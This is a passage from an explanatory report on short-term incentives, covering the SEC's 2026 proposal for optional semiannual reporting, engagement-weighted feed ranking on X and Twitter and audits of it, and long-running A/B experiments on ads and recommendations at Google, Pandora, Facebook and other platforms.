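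The periods also differ. American companies that began quarterly reporting in the 1950s or 1960s often gave investors figures they could not get elsewhere. By 2007, analysts were forecasting large companies' earnings and executives were issuing guidance, regardless of what the law required. If the pressure now comes from those forecasts, removing one compulsory report will leave most of it in place.

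The studies suggest that requiring companies to publish profits more often can reduce investment, particularly where investors previously had little information. They give much less support to the claim that investment will recover if the law allows companies to report less often. Companies can keep reporting as often after the requirement ends, and most of the British companies did.

### The proposal to report twice a year

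The United States may soon test that reverse claim. On 5 May 2026 the SEC proposed giving companies the option to file one half-yearly report instead of three quarterly ones (Form 10-Q). They would still file an annual report. The proposal would affect about 6,000 companies. It followed a personal recommendation by President Trump in September 2025 (Ho, 2026, *SEC Proposes Optional Semiannual Reporting for Public Companies*).

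Atkins (2026), in *Statement by Chair Atkins on Proposing Release for Semiannual Reporting*, presents the proposal mainly as part of a plan to encourage more companies to list on the stock market, rather than as a cure for short-sightedness. Atkins, who chairs the SEC, argues that companies and their investors should decide how often to report. In its economic analysis, the SEC accepts that less frequent reports could reduce the incentive to focus on short-term results. But it considers them less likely to affect investments meant to pay off in five or ten years, and adds that executive pay and earnings guidance may matter more.

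Some supporters' main argument is about short-sightedness. FCLTGlobal, the campaigning organization that published the McKinsey survey, wrote to the SEC that the quarterly cycle distorts managers' decisions and attracts short-term investors.

In a survey by the CFA Institute, a professional body for investment analysts, 85 percent of respondents thought managers' incentives and pay were significantly more important for long-term decisions than a 90-day change in reporting frequency. AFREF, an advocacy group, also blames short-sighted behaviour on executive pay, as well as on the threat from hedge funds that buy into a company to extract quick gains. It quotes the British study's conclusion that half-yearly reporting isn't an effective remedy. The Committee on Capital Markets Regulation, a research organization, reviewed the literature and called the benefits of half-yearly reporting unclear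 (CCMR, 2026).

Opponents also argue that less frequent reporting would harm investors. The Council of Institutional Investors (CII, 2026) says it would make a company's performance harder to follow over time. In *SEC's quarterly reporting retreat meets an investor revolt*, Almazora (2026) reports that three professional bodies warned of wider information gaps and higher costs for advisers and their clients. The SEC's analysis gives some support to the concern about information gaps. It cites Stoumbos (2023), who found that the advantage of well-informed investors over others grows steadily between earnings announcements and shrinks when the next one arrives. Such an advantage can come from satellite images of shops' car parks, for example, which some investors can buy but most can't.

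Longer gaps between reports could even increase the pressure on managers. If six months of news arrives at once, share prices may move more on each report. There would be fewer reports, but each would matter more to a manager about to sell shares.

Whether any of this happens depends on what companies do with the option. Rice Business points out that investors rarely first learn of earnings from Form 10-Q. Companies commonly announce them in a press release and a conference call. A company that files half-yearly but still announces quarterly earnings will save some paperwork, but its managers will face much the same target as before.

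The Regulatory Review's *Assessing the Frequency of Quarterly Earnings Reports* (2022) describes a proposal by the law professor James Park to increase disclosure rather than reduce it. Companies would have to publish earnings projections every quarter, together with the assumptions behind them. Investors could then see why a figure was low and would react less to it, which would weaken the incentive to prop it up. In Stein's terms, the proposal would reduce the manager's hidden information without changing the reporting schedule.

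Keep It Quarterly's campaign page *200,000 Said No. The SEC Chairman Calls It a 'Misunderstanding.'* (2026) counts more than 200,000 public comments on the SEC's semi-annual reporting proposal, 99 percent of them opposed, and reports that the chairman attributed them to a misunderstanding. Zach (2026), in *SEC Semi-Annual Reporting Proposal Tracker (S7-2026-15)*, used language models to sort the first 273 letters and found only 9 in support. People who write to a regulator are not a representative sample, and their letters are better evidence of what investors want than of how companies invest.

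According to *A one-person quorum* (Behar, 2026), an opinion article opposing the SEC's planned change to the quarterly reporting rule, the SEC had only two of its five commissioners by late October and had not yet made the change. On 24 November, Knowledge at Wharton's *How Would Semi-Annual Reporting Affect Firms, Investors, and Capital Formation?* (2026) still described the change as a proposal, and presented the view of a group of Wharton professors that the proposal overstates the benefits and understates the harms. American companies were therefore still subject to the 1970 quarterly rule at the start of December 2026.

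### What investors can see

The case that short-sightedness is a minor problem begins with the share price. A share is a claim on all of a company's future profits, so its price should fall when the company damages its future and rise when the company makes a good investment. If a research programme costs 10 this year and investors think its results are worth 15 today, the company's market value should rise by 5, even though this year's profit falls by 10.

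Drug development shows that investors do reward such spending. Commenters told the SEC that share prices of biotechnology companies with no revenue may respond more to clinical trials and regulators' decisions than to quarterly accounts. Investors buy these shares even though the companies lose money every quarter. Amazon also reported little or no profit for years while it built warehouses and data centres, and its market value grew greatly.

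But investors have to know what the company spent the money on. In the worked example of Stein's model, each unexplained dollar of lost earnings reduced market value by five dollars. The programme that would add 5 to the company's value if investors understood it would instead subtract 50 until its results appeared. A share price can encourage managers to be patient about a clinical trial that investors are following, but it does much less to encourage spending on staff training, maintenance or customer service.

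In *Are US Companies Too Short-Term Oriented?* (2018), Steven Kaplan, a finance professor at the University of Chicago, notes that critics have accused US companies of short-termism since around 1980. If they had been right, decades of neglected investment should have reduced corporate profits by then, yet profits were near record highs as a share of national income. Kaplan also considers venture capital funds, which invest in young companies for years at a time. If listed companies were passing up good long-term projects, these funds should have earned unusually high returns by taking them on, but as a group they did not earn such returns after the late 1990s.

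Profits are an imperfect test, though. They may be high because companies face less competition, which would also let a company neglect its future for longer without losing customers. The evidence on venture capital avoids this problem, but it covers only projects that a start-up can take on, which excludes the maintenance of an existing company.

In *Missing the Target* (2022), Mark Roe of Harvard Law School argues that if stock-market pressure were reducing investment across the economy, the damage should be worst in the United States, where that pressure is strongest. He finds that investment in buildings and equipment also weakened in Europe and Japan, and that American research spending rose. Several of the most valuable American companies are technology firms that spend heavily on research. Roe accepts that some companies behave short-sightedly, but argues that a competitor, a private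 company or a start-up can often pursue the good projects they give up, so the economy as a whole needn't be harmed.

### Listed and private companies

Another way to isolate the stock market's influence is to compare listed companies with similar private ones. *Corporate Investment and Stock Market Listing* (Asker, Farre-Mensa and Ljungqvist, 2015) does this using data on private American companies, most of which have few owners and no outside shareholders watching their quarterly earnings. Among companies of similar size in the same industry, the private ones invested substantially more and responded more strongly when their investment opportunities improved. The gap was largest in industries where share prices react most to earnings news, as Stein's model predicts.

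That last result is the most persuasive, because a general difference between listed and private companies wouldn't obviously vary with how share prices react. But companies choose whether to list, and those that do may differ in ways that size and industry don't capture. The study also measured investment by growth in fixed assets such as buildings and machinery, which excludes spending on research.

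Feldman, Kawano and colleagues (2021), in *Investment Differences between Public and Private Firms*, used American tax returns, which cover many more private companies and include research spending. They found that listed companies invested more than private ones, especially in research. A stock market listing may make it easier to raise money for risky projects, which could outweigh any pressure to cut them. The 2003 survey of executives found no clear difference between private and listed companies.

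### The cost to growth

Stephen Terry's *The Macro Impact of Short-Termism* (2023) connects the behaviour of individual companies to the whole economy. Terry found that companies that just met analysts' forecasts had slower growth in research spending and produced less innovation afterwards than companies that just missed them. Caskey and Ozel had already found higher injury rates at companies that just met forecasts. Terry also found that managers who just missed a forecast received lower pay, although executives in the 2003 survey had ranked bonuses low among their reasons for meeting targets.

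A company that cuts research this quarter may restore it next quarter, and rivals may do more research when it does less. To account for these responses, Terry built a mathematical model of an economy that grows through research, and chose its parameters to match the behaviour of real companies. In the model, pressure to meet targets helps by disciplining managers who would otherwise run the company in their own interest, but it also makes them vary research spending to reach the targets.

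Terry estimated that the pressure lowers economic growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, and people's welfare by about 1 percent. Over fifty years, the slower growth would leave the economy about 2.5 percent smaller than it would otherwise be. An annual loss this small wouldn't show up in the national figures that Kaplan and Roe examine, so their evidence doesn't contradict the estimate. The estimate depends on the model, and it concerns research, which companies disclose in their accounts. If managers cut maintenance and training more readily than research, as Stein expects, the full loss could be larger.

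### How large and how general

These studies fall far short of showing that quarterly capitalism has caused a general decline in investment. The effect with the strongest causal evidence, that of vesting, is a modest reduction in investment at particular times. The only very large estimate comes from American companies between 1950 and 1970, and the British evidence gives little reason to expect such a large effect today. Terry's estimate is a small fraction of ordinary annual growth, even though it assumes that short-term pressure affects research throughout the economy.

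Short-sighted decisions can do serious harm at some companies even if the average effect is small. They are most likely when an executive is about to sell shares or a company is within a cent or two of its earnings forecast, and outsiders can't see what the company is giving up. Large, well-informed shareholders seem to reduce the problem. Companies with a visible long-term project and investors who understand it can lose money for years without much pressure to stop.

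Quarterly reporting doesn't make companies reliably neglect the future. The American companies in the vesting study reported every quarter throughout the study period, but their investment varied with when their chief executives could sell their shares.

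## Ranking by engagement and what users say they want

In Stein's model, investors see a company's earnings but not what its manager gave up to achieve those earnings. Social media companies similarly can record every like, reply and minute of viewing, but they can't observe whether users later think the time was well spent. Most of them choose what to show people mainly by predicting the behaviour they can record.

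### From candidate posts to a sorted feed

X, called Twitter until July 2023, publishes code for its main feed, and the notes released with the May version describe each step (X, 2026). When a user opens the feed, the system gathers candidate posts. Some are recent posts from accounts the user follows, and others come from a platform-wide search for posts that match the user's past behaviour. Filters remove duplicates, old posts, posts the user has already seen and posts from blocked accounts.

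A machine-learning model then estimates the probability that this user will take each of 15 actions on each remaining post. Eleven of them suggest interest, such as liking, replying, sharing, lingering or following the author. The other four suggest dislike: choosing "not interested", muting the author, blocking the author and reporting the post. The system multiplies each probability by a weight and adds up the results:

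score = w₁ × P(like) + w₂ × P(reply) + w₃ × P(share) + …

Signs of dislike have negative weights. After some adjustments, such as lowering the scores of repeated posts by one author, the system sorts the posts and shows those with the highest scores.

Twitter's 2023 ranker worked in much the same way. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us*, Twitter was the first major platform to publish such a formula. CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reports that a like counted half as much as a retweet, and a reply 27 times as much as a retweet. Another reading of the code puts a reply at 13.5 retweets, but either way a reply counted far more than a like.

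Suppose a simpler ranker uses only three actions to order two posts, one insulting a politician the user dislikes and the other explaining how to fix a bicycle. The numbers are invented.

| Action | Weight | Probability for the insult | Probability for the repair guide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 1 | 4% | 20% |
| Reply | 20 | 5% | 1% |
| "Not interested" | −40 | 1% | 0.1% |
| **Score** | | **0.64** | **0.36** |

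The formula ranks the insult first. The user might well choose the guide if asked which post they would rather have seen, but the formula doesn't include that answer. The "not interested" button lowers the insult's score, but people press it so rarely that its weight would have to be about −71 to reverse the order. Halving the weight on replies would also put the guide first. The order therefore depends on the company's choice of weights as well as on the user's behaviour.

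If the user replies to the insult, the reply becomes part of the history the model uses for its next predictions. Engineers also retrain such models on new behaviour. The model then predicts a higher chance of a reply to similar posts, and people who notice which posts draw replies may write more like them.

Nearly all of these actions happen within minutes, so the feedback horizon is very short. Following an author is a partial exception, because it changes what the user sees for as long as they keep following.

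### Two selves with one account

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) presents a mathematical model of social media. It introduces the model with the example of a host who sees a guest empty a bowl of potato chips and refills it, although the guest was hoping someone would take it away. The model assumes that the platform aims only to make its users happy, so none of the problems in the model come from pursuing advertising money.

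Each user in the model has a reflective self, whose judgement counts as what the user really wants, and an impulsive self. After each post, the reflective self still wants more with probability q, so it wants 1/(1 − q) posts on average. Each of these posts is worth v on average, and viewing it means giving up W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing.

The impulsive self reacts faster. With probability p, a post tempts the user straight on to the next one, whatever the reflective self wants. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness. Once the reflective self has had enough, the user scrolls on until a post fails to tempt them. That takes p/(1 − p) further posts on average, and each costs W and gives nothing in return. Therefore

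posts per session = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

net value per session = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

The reflective self can foresee the wasted time, and keeps the user away if the net value of a visit would be negative. With v = 2 and W = 1, the formulas give these results:

| Content | q | p | Posts per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 0.8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| Holds the user's real interest for longer | 0.875 | 0 | 8 | 8 |
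| More moreish | 0.8 | 0.75 | 8 | 2 |
| More moreish still | 0.8 | 0.833 | 10 | 0 |

Sessions grow from five posts to eight whether a platform moves from the first row to the second or to the third, but the user gains 3 in one case and loses 3 in the other. The platform can't tell the two cases apart by session length, however many sessions it records.

If the content becomes any more moreish than in the last row, the user stops visiting. Engagement would climb steadily and then collapse, which may explain why some very active users suddenly delete their accounts.

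In this model, a platform that optimized engagement over a longer horizon, counting future visits as well as the current session, would avoid driving users away but would still choose the last row. Users keep visiting as long as a visit is no worse than staying away, so the platform gets the most engagement, now and later, by leaving them with almost no benefit from visiting.

More moreish content may also be more enjoyable, so it isn't always worse. Suppose v and p rise by the same amount from their values in the first row. Net value then climbs from 5 to about 6.5 as sessions lengthen to an average of 6.2 posts, so engagement is a good guide up to that point. It is a bad guide beyond that, because net value falls as sessions get longer and reaches zero when they average about 14.5 posts.

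Kleinberg and colleagues prove that the most engaging content can differ from the most valuable in only two ways. It may be more moreish, or it may hold the user's interest for longer while giving less value per post. The second can happen even if users have no impulsive side. For example, someone who needs to fix a tap might stop after one clear video but sit through ten confusing ones because they still need the answer. They also prove that if none of the available content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, maximizing engagement gives users nearly the most value they could get.

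A platform needs to know more than session length to tell which situation it is in. It could ask users how many posts they had wanted to see. Users in the second row of the table would say eight, and those in the third would say five. The platform could also check whether changes that raise engagement tend to lower users' ratings of their sessions. But it shouldn't aim only to minimize unwanted scrolling, because that goal would be fully met if users never visited.

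The model simplifies by assuming that past viewing doesn't change users' tastes and that users can correctly estimate what a visit will be worth. It also treats the reflective self as always right, although people can be wrong on reflection too. It shows that engagement can diverge from value even on a well-meaning platform, but not how often this happens.

### What Twitter users thought of their feeds

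In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) audited real Twitter feeds to compare ranking by engagement with what users say they want. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. Each user could take part up to four times, and together they completed 1,730 sessions.

In each session, a browser extension collected the first ten posts from the user's engagement-ranked feed while hiding them from the user. The researchers also collected the ten most recent posts from accounts the user followed, which is what a chronological feed would have contained. The user then answered questions about all the posts in random order. The chronological posts help separate the effect of ranking from the effect of users' choices about whom to follow, because someone who follows angry accounts will see angry posts in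 either feed.

The study reports differences in standard deviations (SD), based on how much chronological feeds varied from one user to another. Posts in the ranked feed expressed 0.47 SD more anger than those in the chronological feed, and political posts expressed 0.75 SD more. The ranked feed also contained 0.24 SD more hostility towards the poster's political opponents. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023), an earlier version of the paper, reports that on average about 8.5 percent of chronological posts expressed such hostility, compared with 11.6 percent of ranked posts.

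Readers felt 0.27 SD angrier after the ranked posts. They also felt 0.17 SD worse about the other political side and slightly better about their own. They reported more happiness, sadness and anxiety too. The researchers had expected happiness to rise and the three negative emotions to fall, because a platform needs its users to come back. They also had the language model GPT-4 rate the posts, and its ratings likewise showed more anger and hostility in the ranked feed.

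For the survey's measure of stated preference, users said whether they wanted to be shown posts like the one they were rating. "Yes" counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1. Across all posts, users slightly preferred the ranked feed, which averaged 0.53 against 0.51 for the chronological one, a difference of 0.06 SD. For political posts, they preferred the chronological feed, which averaged 0.52 against 0.47 for the ranked one, a difference of 0.18 SD.

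People did not dislike the feed Twitter's ranking gave them, and even its political posts received more "yes" than "no" answers. But the improvement in ratings was tiny, whereas Twitter's own experiments had found that the ranked feed made people spend more time on the platform. Moreish content would produce this pattern, though the audit can't confirm that explanation because it didn't measure how long users stayed or whether they regretted it.

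The participants were younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey and more likely to be Democrats (56 percent compared with 43 percent). They also had to consider every post, whereas people normally scroll past many. In surveys, some people may say they want more serious posts than they actually enjoy, or give the answer they think researchers would like.

### Sorting by stated preference

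Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a different feed from the ten posts each user had rated highest out of roughly twenty, with ties broken at random. The table compares both feeds with the chronological one, in standard deviations (SD).

| Measure | Engagement ranking | Stated-preference ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 | +0.11 |
| Hostility towards the author's opponents | +0.24 | +0.05 |
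| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 | +0.04 |
| Readers' anger | +0.27 | +0.10 |
| Readers' happiness | +0.12 | +0.44 |

Ranking by stated preference removed most, but not all, of the extra anger and hostility. Users' ratings also rose by more than one standard deviation, as expected, because the researchers had selected the posts by those same ratings. A real platform would have to predict ratings for posts users hadn't rated, and would do less well.

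Sorting by stated preference made the feed calmer, but it could also show people more of what they already believe. Hostility fell almost entirely because users saw fewer attacks on their own side, while attacks on the other side were about as common as before. Similarly, the feed was less partisan mainly because it contained fewer posts from the other side. On Facebook, by contrast, Agan and colleagues had found that using stated preferences reduced the share of posts from a user's own racial or religious group. People may favour their own political side deliberately as well as on impulse.

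This drawback may be avoidable. In another version, Milli and colleagues broke ties in favour of posts without hostility. Hostility fell to 0.25 SD below the chronological feed, without the increased exposure to like-minded posts. Users' ratings were just as high, because many posts had tied and the researchers could choose among them without lowering the ratings. Both versions drew on only about twenty posts per user, half of them chosen by Twitter's engagement ranking. A platform could search a much larger pool, which might include more civil posts from the other side.

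A platform can also combine the two signals by adding a predicted survey answer to its weighted sum. In the earlier example, suppose the user has a 20 percent chance of saying "yes" to the insult and an 80 percent chance of saying "yes" to the repair guide. If that answer has a weight of 1, the insult scores 0.84 and the guide 1.16, so the guide comes first. According to a workshop of experts from seven platforms, cited by Milli and colleagues, many platforms already do something similar, and some have found that it helps them keep users. But survey answers are scarce compared with clicks, and engagement still dominates most rankings.

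The audit compares two signals with equally short feedback horizons and shows that they can produce quite different feeds. Some of the harm that critics attribute to short-term feedback may therefore come from what a platform measures rather than how soon it measures it. Users rated the posts within the same session, so the study can't show whether a feed based on those ratings would leave them more satisfied in the long run. Testing that would take experiments lasting months.

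### Other tests on the same platform

A separate audit from the same period, *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter’s recommender systems* (Bouchaud, Chavalarias and Panahi, 2023), also found more emotional posts in ranked feeds than in chronological ones. Ranking reduced the visibility of posts with no likes by about 88 percent.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, tested what happens when people use a feed for longer. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned active American users of X to the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 completed the final survey. Before the experiment, 76 percent had been using the ranked feed.

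Among people who had used the chronological feed, switching to the ranked one raised engagement by 0.14 SD and moved opinions on policy and current events 0.12 SD in a conservative direction. It had no significant effect on wellbeing or on affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings towards their own party and the other one. The readers in the earlier audit who felt worse about the other side just after seeing a post may therefore not have felt that way for long. The wellbeing result also fits the idea that more engagement doesn't necessarily make users better off, though the question was about life in general and could easily miss a small change in how people felt about their feeds.

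People who switched from the ranked feed to the chronological one showed no comparable change in opinion. Gauthier and colleagues suggest this is because the ranked feed changes whom people follow. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative political activists, while people who left it kept following the same accounts. The two groups had chosen different feeds before the experiment, so differences in personality could also contribute.

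If the researchers are right about following, Milli and colleagues may have underestimated the effect of ranking. Most X users start with the ranked feed, so it had probably already influenced which accounts the audit's participants followed, and therefore what appeared in their chronological feeds. A ranker that scores only immediate actions would also be able to affect users after they stop using it, because the accounts it led them to follow would keep shaping their feeds for months.

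Ranking may still be able to change polarization, even though switching to the ranked feed had no effect on it. The switch changes many things at once, including more entertainment and fewer posts from news organizations. Gauthier and colleagues cite another experiment on X that changed only the position of posts expressing partisan hostility or anti-democratic attitudes, and this affected how people felt about the other party. Milli and colleagues cite a test by Piccardi and colleagues in which moving hostile posts down the feed didn't reduce liking or sharing. A platform may therefore be able to show less hostility without losing much engagement, at least at first.

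All of these experiments took place on one platform, and the audits and the seven-week experiment tested rankers from 2023. PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* reports that X has since rebuilt its system around a model adapted from the chatbot Grok and released the code in January 2026. The size of the effects may therefore have changed. But the new ranker still adds up weighted predictions of immediate actions, and only one of those actions, pressing the "not interested" button, directly expresses a preference about what to see.

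## Experiments long enough to show delayed effects

Before a company changes the weights in its ranking formula, it usually runs an A/B test, in which a random sample of users gets the new version and is compared with users who still have the old one. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) summarizes a workshop on A/B tests with 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities. Platforms with more than 10 million monthly users run at least 10,000 tests a year, and most tests last two weeks or less. The companies care about results over a quarter or a year, so they extrapolate from these short tests.

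### How a two-week test can mislead

Suppose a search engine that shows two ads with every search adds a third. The numbers are invented.

| | Two ads | Three ads, first two weeks | Three ads, six months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searches | 100 | 100 | 90 |
| Ads shown | 200 | 300 | 270 |
| Share of ads clicked | 2% | 2% | 1.3% |
| **Paid clicks** | **4** | **6** | **3.5** |

Paid clicks rise by half during the test, but six months later they are 12 percent below where they started. Users have learned that the ads are rarely worth reading and now skip even the good ones, and some people search elsewhere. The test shows a gain when the long-term effect is a loss, because it captures all of the immediate increase but ends before most of the decline.

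Habit delays the loss further, since someone who opens an app every morning may keep doing so for weeks after it gets worse. People also try new features simply because they are new, which inflates the gain. If a company reports average time per active user, everyone who quits drops out of the average, and the more patient users who remain make the change look harmless. Short tests also include too few occasional users, because anyone who doesn't visit during the test can't take part.

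According to the workshop participants, a ranking change on social media takes about a month to have half its final effect on the number of daily users. If the effect approaches its final size exponentially, the average effect over a two-week test is only about 15 percent of the final effect.

### Holdout groups and identical treatment

The simplest remedy is to keep a random group of users on the old version for months or years. Collis explains in *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* that platforms such as Facebook keep a holdout group that receives none of the changes under test, so the company can measure their combined effect over time. However, engineers have to maintain the old version, which is expensive, and its users miss any improvements.

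A long comparison also mixes the direct effect of the ads users see now with the effect of what they learned from earlier ads. If one group sees more ads than the other, the groups will click differently whatever they have learned. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, describe how Google separated the two effects. The learned effect was small, and a change of season or a software update could shift the direct effect by more than that. So after months of different treatment, Google showed both groups the same ads. Any remaining gap had to come from what the users had experienced before.

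This method gives no result until the treatment ends. To track users' learning during the treatment, Google added another group, made up of different users each day. They came from a large pool that normally saw the old ads, and they saw the new ads for that day only. On any given day, these users and the long-exposed group saw the same ads, but only the long-exposed group had months of experience with them.

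Google identified users by cookies, small files that a website stores in a browser, so it was following browsers that kept their cookies rather than people. Hohnhold and colleagues doubted that this explained their results, because ad quality predicted how behaviour would change, and it's hard to see why it would predict an effect caused by cookies. Google has kept using fixed groups. In a test described in its *EU 2025 Report on the Value of News Content* (2025), users stayed in the same group through day 78 so that the company could see the effect of prolonged exposure.

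### Ads on Google and Pandora

Hohnhold and colleagues followed ten changes to the number and ranking of Google's search ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved towards a new level, quickly at first and then more slowly. Hohnhold and O'Brien (2015) report in *Focus on the Long-Term* that the direction depended on how relevant the earlier ads had been and how good the pages they linked to were. People learned to ignore ads after seeing poor ones, an effect the researchers call ads blindness, and to look at ads after seeing good ones.

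In 2011 Google changed the auction that decides which ads appear, giving more weight to users' satisfaction after a click. It also cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50 percent over two years, which Hohnhold and colleagues say benefited both users and the business. They worked in Google's search ads group, so their account isn't independent, but Google's decision is good evidence that the company believed the result.

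The finding doesn't mean that fewer ads are always better. Sahni and Zhang (2024) later found that people used a search engine more when its ads were more prominent, perhaps because the ads were informative. That explanation fits Google's emphasis on quality.

On the music service Pandora, ads interrupt the songs, so listeners can't learn to look past them. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment with almost 35 million listeners that ran from June 2014 to April 2016. Pandora randomly assigned listeners to nine groups, one for each combination of three, four or six ad breaks an hour and an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. Listeners stayed in the same group for all 21 months. Pandora couldn't always sell every slot, and the experiment covered only its mobile apps, so the group assigned the most ads heard 5.0 an hour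 and the group assigned the fewest heard 2.7, compared with 3.6 in the control group.

Each additional ad per hour reduced listening in the final month by about 2 percent. The effect kept growing for most of the experiment and levelled off only after 12 to 15 months. An experiment lasting a month or two would have underestimated the effect by a factor of three.

About 18 percent of the lost listening came from people listening for less time on the days they used the service, 42 percent from people listening on fewer days, and 40 percent from people who didn't listen at all in the final month. A company that measured only the length of each visit would therefore have missed most of the loss.

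Even in the long experiment, more ads probably raised Pandora's revenue, though by less than a short experiment would have suggested. At the end, the group with the most ads heard 38 percent more ads an hour than the control group and listened for 2.9 percent fewer hours, so it still heard roughly a third more ads in total. If advertisers paid the same price for each ad, Pandora earned more from these listeners. This calculation is rough because extra ads may sell for less, but the price would have to fall by about a quarter to cancel the gain. More ads also led more people to buy the ad-free subscription, then $4.99 a month.

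A later Pandora experiment included more than seven million users. According to *Personalizing Ad Load to Optimize Subscription and Ad Revenues*, listening took more than a year to settle after a change in the number of ads, while subscriptions settled in less than six months.

### Notifications and clickbait

A notification can bring someone back to an app within seconds, so sending fewer tends to look like a mistake at first. Facebook tested this for more than a year by sending some users only the notifications it judged relevant to them. Sigerson and colleagues report that these users initially spent less time on the app than the comparison group, but more after a year. Users may have started paying attention to notifications again once most were worth opening, though the result doesn't establish why.

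Instagram, which Meta owns along with Facebook, later found another way to send fewer notifications. It had been choosing them by how likely people were to click. But someone who was about to open the app anyway may well click, so a click doesn't show that the notification caused the visit. Meta (2022) describes a model that instead estimates how much difference a notification will make. With this model, Instagram sent substantially fewer notifications without any decline in engagement.

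More prompting can still increase use in the long run. Pinterest spent more than a year testing badges, the small markers on an app's icon that signal something new. The badges raised the number of daily users by 7 percent at first and by 2.5 percent in the long run. A short test would have overstated the lasting benefit but correctly shown that there was one.

Several of the clearest reversals involve low-quality content. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) describes a group of Facebook users whose feeds had fewer of the usual penalties for clickbait and for pages that exist mainly to display ads. After a month, these users were more active by most measures and saw about 0.4 percent more posts. After two years, they were less active than other users. Facebook's ranking probably changed a good deal in that time, so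 the two measurements may not be directly comparable.

YouTube tested lowering the ranking of videos it classed as "trashy" or tabloid-style. Watch time was down 0.5 percent after three weeks, but after three months it had recovered and passed that of the holdout group. Microsoft's search engine Bing deliberately gave some users less relevant results. These users put more effort into rewording their searches, which could look like higher engagement, but they gradually came back less often.

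### When the early result holds

Sigerson and colleagues report broad agreement that such reversals are rare. Reversals occur mainly with changes to content quality, with some pricing tests, and with games that push players to spend so much that they leave. In 95 percent of 200 A/B tests at Netflix, the company would have made the same decision after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft researchers reported in 2012 that they couldn't find an experiment in which a statistically significant effect later became significant in the opposite direction.

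*Estimating Effects of Long-Term Treatments* (2023) describes a change to the Chinese app WeChat, which began showing people's recently used mini-programs (small apps that run inside WeChat) in their search history. People searched more, as intended, and the increase shrank slightly but lasted.

This evidence is reassuring about routine changes but less so about changes whose effects appear slowly. Two months is long enough to catch most novelty effects, but listeners at Pandora were still adjusting after a year. Teams also tend to stop experiments with very large effects, good or bad, so the long-running ones aren't a representative sample. If a platform that runs 10,000 tests a year had Netflix's 5 percent disagreement rate, two-month tests would change 500 of its decisions each year.

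Ranking by engagement has kept working over long periods, at least by the platforms' own measures. Cunningham and colleagues report that several platforms kept some users on mostly chronological feeds for months or years, and that those users spent much less time there and were less likely to keep coming back. In tests in 2020, such feeds reduced time spent by 20 percent on Facebook and 10 percent on Instagram over three months. Users in Twitter's chronological holdout, which began in 2016, saw about 38 percent fewer posts a day. The regular feeds also included quality filters and other adjustments, so engagement predictions don't explain the whole difference. Still, the results are evidence against the idea that engagement ranking soon tires users out. They don't show that users are better off, because people might keep returning even when a visit is barely worth their time, as they do in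 Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

Some effects disappear as soon as the treatment stops. In *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, Holtz, Carterette and colleagues studied about 850,000 paying Spotify users in 17 countries who had never played a podcast on the service. For two weeks in spring 2019, all of them saw a row labelled "Podcasts to Try". For half of them, a model chose the podcasts based on the music they listened to. The others saw the most popular podcasts among people of their age, gender and country.

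The personalized row led to 28.9 percent more podcast plays per user. Among people who played any podcast, it also reduced the diversity of subjects by about 11.5 percent on a standard measure. Both differences shrank quickly after the test ended, and some of the effects vanished. The researchers followed the users until mid-July and concluded that a company can still "course correct" if personalization has unwanted effects.

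That may be too optimistic for a feed people use every day. The row disappeared as soon as someone played or followed a podcast, so the treatment was brief even for a two-week test. The number of podcasts on Spotify's home screen also varied considerably in the following months, which makes the later comparison harder to interpret. Holtz and colleagues acknowledge that longer exposure might have different effects.

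### When the recommender learns too

Google's method attributes any gap that remains under identical treatment to changes in the users. A modern feed complicates this because the recommender also learns, so two people using the same software can see different videos because of what each watched last month.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign on one of China's largest short-video platforms that was meant to get users to go to bed. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded short videos telling viewers it was late. For about a week in spring 2022, the platform ranked these videos higher between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random tenth of its users, until each user had received one. The researchers compared 100,000 of these users with 100,000 others.

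The campaign increased late-night use by 14.75 percent and total use by 2.18 percent. Eight weeks after it ended, late-night use was still 3.6 percent higher. Luo and colleagues think the reminders revealed that the recommender had underestimated these users' interest in celebrity content. The recommender then changed their feeds, showing them, for example, about 4 percent more videos about games and 2 percent fewer about books.

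The randomized comparison is good evidence that the campaign backfired, but the explanation is less certain. Someone who starts staying up later may see a different mix of videos anyway. Treated users also watched a larger share of what the platform recommended in almost every category, so their own tastes or habits may have changed too. The effect is also surprisingly large. Only 18 percent of the treated group received a reminder, and the researchers estimate that late-night use nearly doubled among people who received one because of the campaign.

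Lasting effects can also come from other people's reactions. *How Do Content Producers Respond to Engagement on Social Media Platforms?* (Mummalaneni, Yoganarasimhan and Pathak, 2026) reports an experiment with 4.9 million users in which Twitter showed some people's posts to others more often for two weeks. The people whose posts it promoted spent more time on Twitter in the two weeks after the promotion ended. Most spent only about eight seconds longer, on average, for each additional like, reply or share, but the most responsive 1 percent spent more than two minutes longer.

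### What was used up, and who paid

In the cases where harm appeared late, the company's early gain came from using up something its users supplied. The second column of the table is an interpretation, because none of the experiments measured trust or habit directly.

| Change | What it probably used up | When the loss appeared | Consequence for the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor search ads (Google) | Attention to ads | In studies of about three months | Fewer clicks on ads |
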